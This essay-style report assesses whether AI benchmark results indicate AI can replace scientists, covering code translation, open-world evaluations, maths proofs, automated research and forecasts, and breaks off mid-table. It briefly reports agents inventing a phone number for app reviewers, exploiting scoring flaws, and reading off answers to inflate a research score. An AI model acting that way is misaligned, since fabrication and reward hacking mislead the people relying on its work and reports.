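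Google's engineers are using Argon agents to translate existing software from C and C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. According to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*, the projects range from libraries with tens of thousands of lines to more than 800,000 lines for Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system. Google audits the new code automatically and manually, runs it in emulation and verifies it before putting it into use, so the amount of code doesn't measure how much the agents can do unsupervised.

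Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* describes another project, in which the model freed over 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. The model had no existing program to copy, but it did have a number to improve.

In all of these projects, the agents had a precise goal and an easy way to measure progress toward it. In the translations and MirrorCode, the original program also contained thousands of decisions about what the software should do. Someone who commissions a new program has to make those decisions, often while discovering that the first version isn't what the users wanted.

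Such conditions are more common than they may seem. Companies maintain a lot of old software, and a team that writes thorough tests before handing over a job can give an agent much of what it has in MirrorCode. Agents may therefore take over long projects in some fields without learning to handle vague ones, because people rearrange the work to suit them. How far this can go depends on how much work it takes to write the specification. For the chemist, a precise goal would help, but checking each candidate catalyst would still take a laboratory experiment.

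### Testing agents outside the benchmark

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do at work. They propose adding open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy, real tasks and study in detail how it approaches them. These tests often use live services, and people may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

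Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers train models on similar tasks, and some benchmark platforms are also used for training. Training a model to score higher can also make it worse at the job. A model that always guesses will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that sometimes declines to answer, but a doctor may need to know when the model is unsure.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do the work may fail because a website requires proof that it is human or a service limits its requests. When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, it is impractical to remove such obstacles by hand or spend $20,000 on each attempt. A benchmark average may therefore be a poor guide to the best an agent can do with a generous budget and occasional help.

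OpenAI created GDPval to compare AI and human work in many occupations, with experts as judges. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the reported results often come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. Grading with a model makes the test cheap to repeat, but it again leaves doubt about whether a professional would accept the work.

For their own first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had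 finished its review.

A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that the app was published. The logs show that the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers and, without being asked, changed its method to use fewer tokens. An employer would want to know about the invented number, but an ordinary benchmark would probably have missed it.

Other open-world evaluations have had mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed them, find that agents stay coherent over long coding projects with a good harness but remain unreliable when they have to operate software by sight. Agents working alone often exploit flaws in the scoring, and human help often decides whether a run succeeds. Most accounts of these experiments come only from the people who ran them.

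These tests are better at showing that agents can do a task than how often they succeed. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a project, a team that makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success to report. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting costs, human interventions and, where affordable, how the success rate changes with the budget or number of attempts. A finished app or compiler is good evidence that agents can sometimes do such work, but without those figures an employer cannot tell whether the next attempt is likely to succeed.

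## Do results on science tests show that AI can replace scientists?

An employer can check a finished app against its specification, but scientists rarely have a specification because part of their job is to decide what is worth finding out. The job has at least six parts, and current tests cover them very unevenly.

| Part of the job | In the chemist's project | What current tests cover |
|---|---|---|
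| Choosing a question | Deciding that a cheaper catalyst is worth eight months | Almost nothing, because people choose the question |
| Designing a study | Choosing which compounds to try, and in what order | Some, mainly for experiments on computers |
| Running it | Making and testing the samples | A lot for code and proofs, little for laboratory work |
| Interpreting results | Working out that a contaminated batch spoiled a comparison | Some, mostly where somebody knows the answer |
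| Judging what matters | Deciding whether mediocre results justify going on | A few small tests with human judges |
| Persuading others | Convincing her employer and other chemists | Very little |

Exams such as GPQA test knowledge that the chemist uses throughout her project, but a model can pass them without doing any of the project's six parts. Running experiments fills most of her eight months, while choosing the question might take an afternoon, but a bad question wastes all the other work. The share of her hours that an AI could take over is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to doing her job.

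### Can AI solve problems that scientists could not?

The best evidence that AI can replace scientists comes from mathematics, which needs no laboratory. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Its attempt at the full set cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solved problem. That is cheap for results that no mathematician had found, although open problems vary greatly in importance and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them. People also did the first part of the research, since Paul Erdős and other mathematicians posed the problems and Adamczewski and Bloom selected them.

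In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical mistake. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem mathematicians care about, because a small error in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

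The manuscripts without a Lean proof are weaker evidence, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. TNW reported that one of the most striking results, a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the company's standard procedure. It is hard to compare 722 with two out of 68 unless we know how many problems the model tried.

An even larger claim followed in November, when the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A single newsletter is weak evidence for a claim this large. If specialists confirm the proof, it will be hard to argue that AI cannot contribute to the most difficult science, though Claude's share of the credit will depend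 on what Alpoge did.

The proof's length also matters because mathematicians usually want a proof to give them an idea they can use elsewhere, and they can't get one from a proof that nobody can read. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days for the first version and 21 hours for the second. A computer can check that a result is true, but interpreting it and judging what it is good for are still separate jobs.

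### What happens when research has a score?

Some research outside mathematics can also be marked automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The weaker model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the aim was to get the stronger model to perform as well as if the labels had been correct.

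The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{method}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's performance and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the larger model's performance with correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

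Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours combined, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, so they did much of the research design too. People chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a different rough starting direction.

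The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried it on a larger model with its normal training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as running code to read off the right answers. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can do research of this kind faster than people, but Anthropic first had to define a numerical score for the research question, and someone had to notice when that score was misleading.

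Agents did less well on a problem that skilled people had already worked on for two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

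METR used the results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. They depend on METR's very uncertain figure of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% of improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

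The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original, though he praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5. The human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent that can test many mediocre ideas may therefore be useful even if its ideas are worse than theirs, as long as each test takes few resources. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gains is out of date.

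### What happens when people have to judge the result?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

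The study comes closer than any exam to testing whether an agent can do a scientist's job, since a person supplied only the question and the verdict. But it covered only two projects. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, almost all by human researchers, and a human team with a 25% chance of acceptance each time would fail twice in a row 56% of the time. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question. It is more telling that the engineering was competent but specialists would not accept the research, because a test that scored only the code would have missed the failure.

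METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer key, and both resemble scientists' routine work, such as deciding whether an experiment would be informative or whether a colleague's reasoning is sound.

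According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful.

These results are evidence against the claim that models can already replace METR's own researchers, but they don't show that poor judgement will always limit them. Going from clearly below a standard to about level with it in one year is fast, even if it is not a doubling every four months. It is hard to fit a trend to such ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects that to remain true of tasks that are hard to verify. It is even harder to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from poor judgement and how much from missing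 background, such as which tests METR has already tried and abandoned.

### Does AI help in a laboratory?

A language model can suggest an experiment, but a person or machine has to handle the samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the only randomised trial of AI help with practical biology, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted a set of standard laboratory tasks.

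In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined analysis suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit and even some harm.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Laboratory work requires skills beyond knowing the protocol, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or that a hand has slipped. The chemist already has those skills, however, and might benefit from better advice about what to try next. The trial also can't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, and a robot laboratory would reduce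 the need for skilled hands. For now, claims that AI can run experiments in chemistry or biology have far less support than claims about mathematics and code.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers have measured AI's effect on AI research more closely than its effect on any other science. AI research is also unusually well suited to automation, because most experiments run on computers and many results come with a score.

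From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined AI research inside Anthropic. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

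The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AI researchers are trying to produce better models, so the index measures the output of their research as well as the models' ability. This makes it more relevant to science than another exam result would be.

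METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

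Most of this help involved assisting people. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez quotes one researcher who described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. In that example, people supply the ideas and decide what counts as promising, while Claude greatly reduces the work of trying each one. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's view in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

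#### How solid is the finding?

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said the details could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence.

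METR does not accept payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, by finding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. These are reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

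Toby Ord makes the strongest objection to the published part. According to Rodriguez, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. That may be true, but readers cannot judge how much the other reasons should offset Ord's correction without seeing them.

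The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. This may be because Anthropic started behind and was catching up, in which case the unusually slow earlier period would exaggerate the change. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

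Gregory Lewis's doubts about the units of capability scales also apply to the claim of "two years of progress in one". METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and nearly every version gave a factor of about two, so it is unlikely that one odd benchmark produced the result. But every version relied on the same kind of scale.

Finally, the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to mark, and progress on less clearly specified work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not accelerated much even while models were solving famous open problems, possibly because many of those tests are nearly saturated.

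The public evidence most reasonably suggests a real acceleration, probably somewhere between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2. Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had told investors that it might do so imminently, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had. Anthropic may want to appear to be moving fast because it is about to sell shares, but crossing the threshold also commits it to costly security measures, so its admission is still some evidence of acceleration.

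#### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" research?

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Naam has criticised the company for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI.

Claude's share of projects can grow without people doing less. Suppose that human researchers lead 100 projects, and cheap agents then make another 35 worth starting. If Claude leads those 35, it leads 26% of the 135 projects, while people still lead 100. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, the index would also be 26%, but the researchers' jobs would have changed much more.

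The newsletter thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the work people still lead is much like the work Claude has already taken over. If Anthropic delegated the easiest quarter of the work first, each further quarter of the work will be harder than the last.

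### Why doesn't a faster scientist mean fewer scientists?

Doing a task, speeding up a scientist and replacing a scientist are different achievements. A simple formula shows how far apart they can be. If AI makes a share $s$ of a researcher's work $k$ times as fast, and she still has to do the rest herself, her total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If AI makes half of a scientist's work 12 times as fast, she works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if that half took no time, she would work at most twice as fast. If AI made 90% of her work 12 times as fast, she would work 5.7 times as fast overall. To replace her, AI would also have to do the remaining 10%, which might include choosing the question and deciding when to stop.

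This may be one reason individual reports of AI's benefits are so much larger than the measured speedup of a whole company. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a company can speed up far less than each of its workers does, for example if they all have to wait for the same computers.

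METR had been sceptical of such surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's earlier trial with experienced programmers also gives reason for caution, since they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

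People report smaller gains from AI when surveys ask about value instead of speed. In a separate survey, also from May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who can write a program in ten minutes will write some that would not have been worth an afternoon's work. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later.

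The amount of code is another imperfect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work, and the implied benefit is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

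So far, at least one leading company is using both more agents and more people. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. Between January and September, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly because of new hires. We would expect this if agents make researchers more valuable. But OpenAI is growing quickly and has plenty of money, so its hiring is a poor guide to what a university or a chemical company would do.

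### What does radiology's experience suggest?

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, systems that read scans have matched or beaten radiologists on many tests, but the profession has grown.

Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) reports that regulators had cleared over 700 AI products for radiology by 2025. That year, diagnostic radiology training programmes in the United States offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists there earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals had more trouble than ever filling vacancies.

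Several of the reasons also appear in the record of AI benchmarks. Each product typically looked for one or a few conditions, so a hospital would have needed dozens of products to cover ordinary work. Accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that had not supplied training data. In one study that Mousa cites, reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. When scans became faster to read, doctors ordered more of them.

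The same could happen in science. If agents make experiments cheaper, laboratories may run more of them and need more people to choose which to run and interpret the results. Hinton's forecast is also a reason not to predict the end of a job from high scores on the part that is easiest to test.

The comparison with radiology has important limits, because radiology's AI products were narrow, while one language model can already write code, search the literature and propose experiments. Much of what kept radiologists in work also had little to do with ability. A licensed doctor must usually sign the report, insurers may not cover a diagnosis by software alone, and somebody has to be liable for a missed tumour. An AI company needs no licence to automate its own research, and can reorganise the work around its agents from one week to the next. If models do learn to choose good questions and judge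 results, AI researchers could lose their role much faster than radiologists have, though the slow, physical part of the chemist's work would still give her some protection.

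## How much weight should beaten benchmarks carry in a forecast?

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. He had some reason for confidence. The Logic Theorist, a program he wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. The chess prediction came true 30 years late. In 1965, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which still hasn't happened. His programs could solve hard problems, but he was wrong to assume that machines would soon be able to do the rest of human work.

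Recent optimists have made similar mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. That prediction was about AI reaching the gold-medal standard on a test, the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were about AI making radiologists obsolete, writing 90% of code, becoming smarter than any human and joining the workforce. Five forecasts are a tiny sample, but better data show a similar split between tests and everything else.

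### Who underestimated the tests?

Expert panels have often underestimated how quickly AI scores would rise on named benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

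The problem set changes over time, so later models could score lower on newer problems. The set was also small. According to a comment below the institute's post, it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI could solve. The experts were still too pessimistic, but only by a few problems on one short test.

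In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider range of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated AI more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though nobody has formally validated the result, and doing so could take years.

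Even people who follow the measurements closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030:

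| Question | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast was the furthest off, and it was too low. This is some evidence against the view that AI does well on tests but is of little use. However, Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

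People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the longer term. Epoch points out that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean.

### How has *AI 2027* done?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

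That average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was well behind the scenario. A member of the project explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly due to a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, not slow growth since. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. Todd puts overall progress by late 2026 at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

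The AI Futures Project moved its own forecasts to later dates during 2025, even though benchmark scores kept rising. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 155.1 in December. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the group used the model it released that December to forecast automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later, from around 2026 in early 2023 to August 2028 by July 2026. Their question requires a single system that passes a Turing test, does well on school mathematics and learns an old Atari game, so the date depends partly on whether anyone builds and tests such a system. Forecasters can also reasonably move a date later while scores are rising, because they may have already expected the rise or learned that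 the scores meant less than they had thought.

### What is one more beaten benchmark worth?

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a forecast. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that general ability is growing, $T$ the hypothesis that developers are mainly optimising for tests, and $E$ a new result. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid T)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other, not how impressive the result is.

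Suppose, for illustration, that a new benchmark has a 90% chance of being beaten within a year if general ability is growing, and an 80% chance if developers are optimising for tests. The likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.8=1.125$, so someone who started at 50% for general ability should move to about 53% when the benchmark is beaten. Ten independent results like this would multiply the odds by $1.125^{10}\approx3.2$ and move the same person from 50% to 76%.

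But the results aren't independent if models beat benchmarks in waves, as Greg Burnham suggests. If models beat ten benchmarks in two waves, and beating any one benchmark in a wave meant they would also beat the rest of that wave, the ten results would count as only two pieces of evidence. The odds would rise by a factor of 1.27, and the forecaster's probability would end at 56%.

Some results are unlikely to come from optimising for tests, such as a correct proof of a famous conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove. If such a result has a probability of 30% under general ability and 3% under test optimisation, it multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by ten, about as much as 20 independent beaten benchmarks would. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that thezvi reported would be evidence of this kind if specialists confirm it.

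A forecaster also has to consider how the results she hears about were selected. If a company tries 1,000 problems and announces only its successes, she should ask how likely it was to solve at least one. That probability can be close to 1 under both hypotheses, even when success on any particular problem would be surprising.

### Real ability that stops at checkable tasks

These two hypotheses leave out a third that many critics would now prefer. Models may have real and fairly broad ability on checkable tasks but lack the judgement needed for long, open-ended projects. With this possibility included, the illustrative probabilities might be:

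| Result | Ability extends to open-ended projects | Real ability, but only on checkable tasks | Developers optimise for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark falls within a year | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| AI proves a famous conjecture | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Specialists accept research for which AI chose the question | 40% | 5% | 2% |

A forecaster who assigns a probability of one third to each hypothesis and then sees ten independent benchmarks beaten will end up with 43% on each of the first two and 13% on test optimisation. The famous proof lowers test optimisation to 2% and raises the other two to 49% each, so the forecaster still has no reason to prefer the first hypothesis to the second. Further beaten benchmarks can't provide one, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. One accepted research project would raise the first hypothesis to 89%.

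This example's weak point is its assumption that a famous proof is equally likely under the first two hypotheses. A mathematician must decide which ideas are worth weeks of work, and an AI that does this well may have some of the judgement that the chemist needs to find her catalyst. If so, the proof should also favour the first hypothesis over the second, by an amount that depends on how the AI found it. A system that tried thousands of approaches and let a proof checker reject the bad ones has shown less judgement than one that chose a promising approach early and kept to it.

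### Which evidence separates the explanations best?

For a forecast about long projects like the chemist's, the kinds of evidence fall roughly in this order, with the most informative first:

| Evidence | What else could explain a good result? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists accept research that AI carried out on an open question | Selective reporting or human help | Original authors rejected both projects in one small study |
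| Agents finish ordinary jobs without help | Staff hand over only suitable jobs | 35% of jobs of 4–8 hours at OpenAI in October 2026 |
| A research company speeds up | More staff or computing power, or catching up with rivals | Probably 1.4 to 2 times at Anthropic |
| AI solves problems that people could not | Ability limited to checkable tasks | Two of 68 Erdős problems, and many claims by companies |
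| AI does well in a new contest of a familiar kind | Practice on similar problems | Full marks at the 2026 mathematical olympiad |
| AI beats an established benchmark | Practice, leaked questions or faulty marking | Most of the tests in the record |

Solved open problems would rank first as evidence that the models have real ability, but they rank lower here because a computer can check many of the solutions. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of one forecaster's predictions, reports that AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that proof checkers had verified them. But several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers on their own, an ability that proof checkers don't test.

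A task's length doesn't move it far up the ranking either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The predicted 90% horizon on the same tasks is only hours or days. If this comes true, it will be strong evidence that models can sustain work over very long tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether they can choose a good direction when nobody can check the choice.

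The best evidence is also scarce and slow to arrive. An accepted research project may take months to complete and review, while a new model comes with dozens of benchmark scores on the day it's released. Each score is weak evidence, and because the scores are correlated, having many of them doesn't make up for that weakness.

### When does a failure count for more than a success?

When general ability and test optimisation would both make a new benchmark likely to be beaten, a failure to beat it is more informative than a success. For example, if the chance of success is 90% under general ability and 80% under test optimisation, the chances of failure are 10% and 20%. One failure therefore halves the odds in favour of general ability, and it takes about six independent successes to restore them.

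For a famous conjecture, by contrast, success is stronger evidence than failure. The probability of a year without a proof is 70% if the systems have general ability and 97% if they are optimised for tests, so such a year multiplies the odds of general ability by only 0.72. A proof would have multiplied them by ten.

These rules apply to both sides. In spring 2025, the best models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, although people found its puzzles easy. Anyone who took those scores as evidence against general ability should have become somewhat less sceptical when a model reached 85% within a year. Likewise, a forecaster who counts every beaten benchmark as evidence for general ability should lose some confidence when models keep failing one.

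A failure is evidence against general capability only if a generally capable system would probably have succeeded. Failures caused by faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified or by the harness on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence, as are most failures on the Erdős problems. The results from MerchantBench, a simulated online shop where beginners far outperformed the best AI, are stronger evidence. If models with good harnesses were still that far behind beginners after another two generations, the case for general planning ability would be much weaker.

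### Where do the leading forecasters disagree?

#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project accepts all four premises of the argument from beaten benchmarks, at least for AI research, but it no longer relies mainly on tests. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Its authors prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, they extrapolate $u-1$, which is zero when AI gives no benefit. For example, if $u$ starts at 1.5 and $u-1$ keeps doubling, $u$ rises to 2, then 3, then 5.

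The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed a great deal. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

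The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. From it, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. Even the most aggressive version of their model, from less than three months earlier, had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. Their methods now give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
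|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
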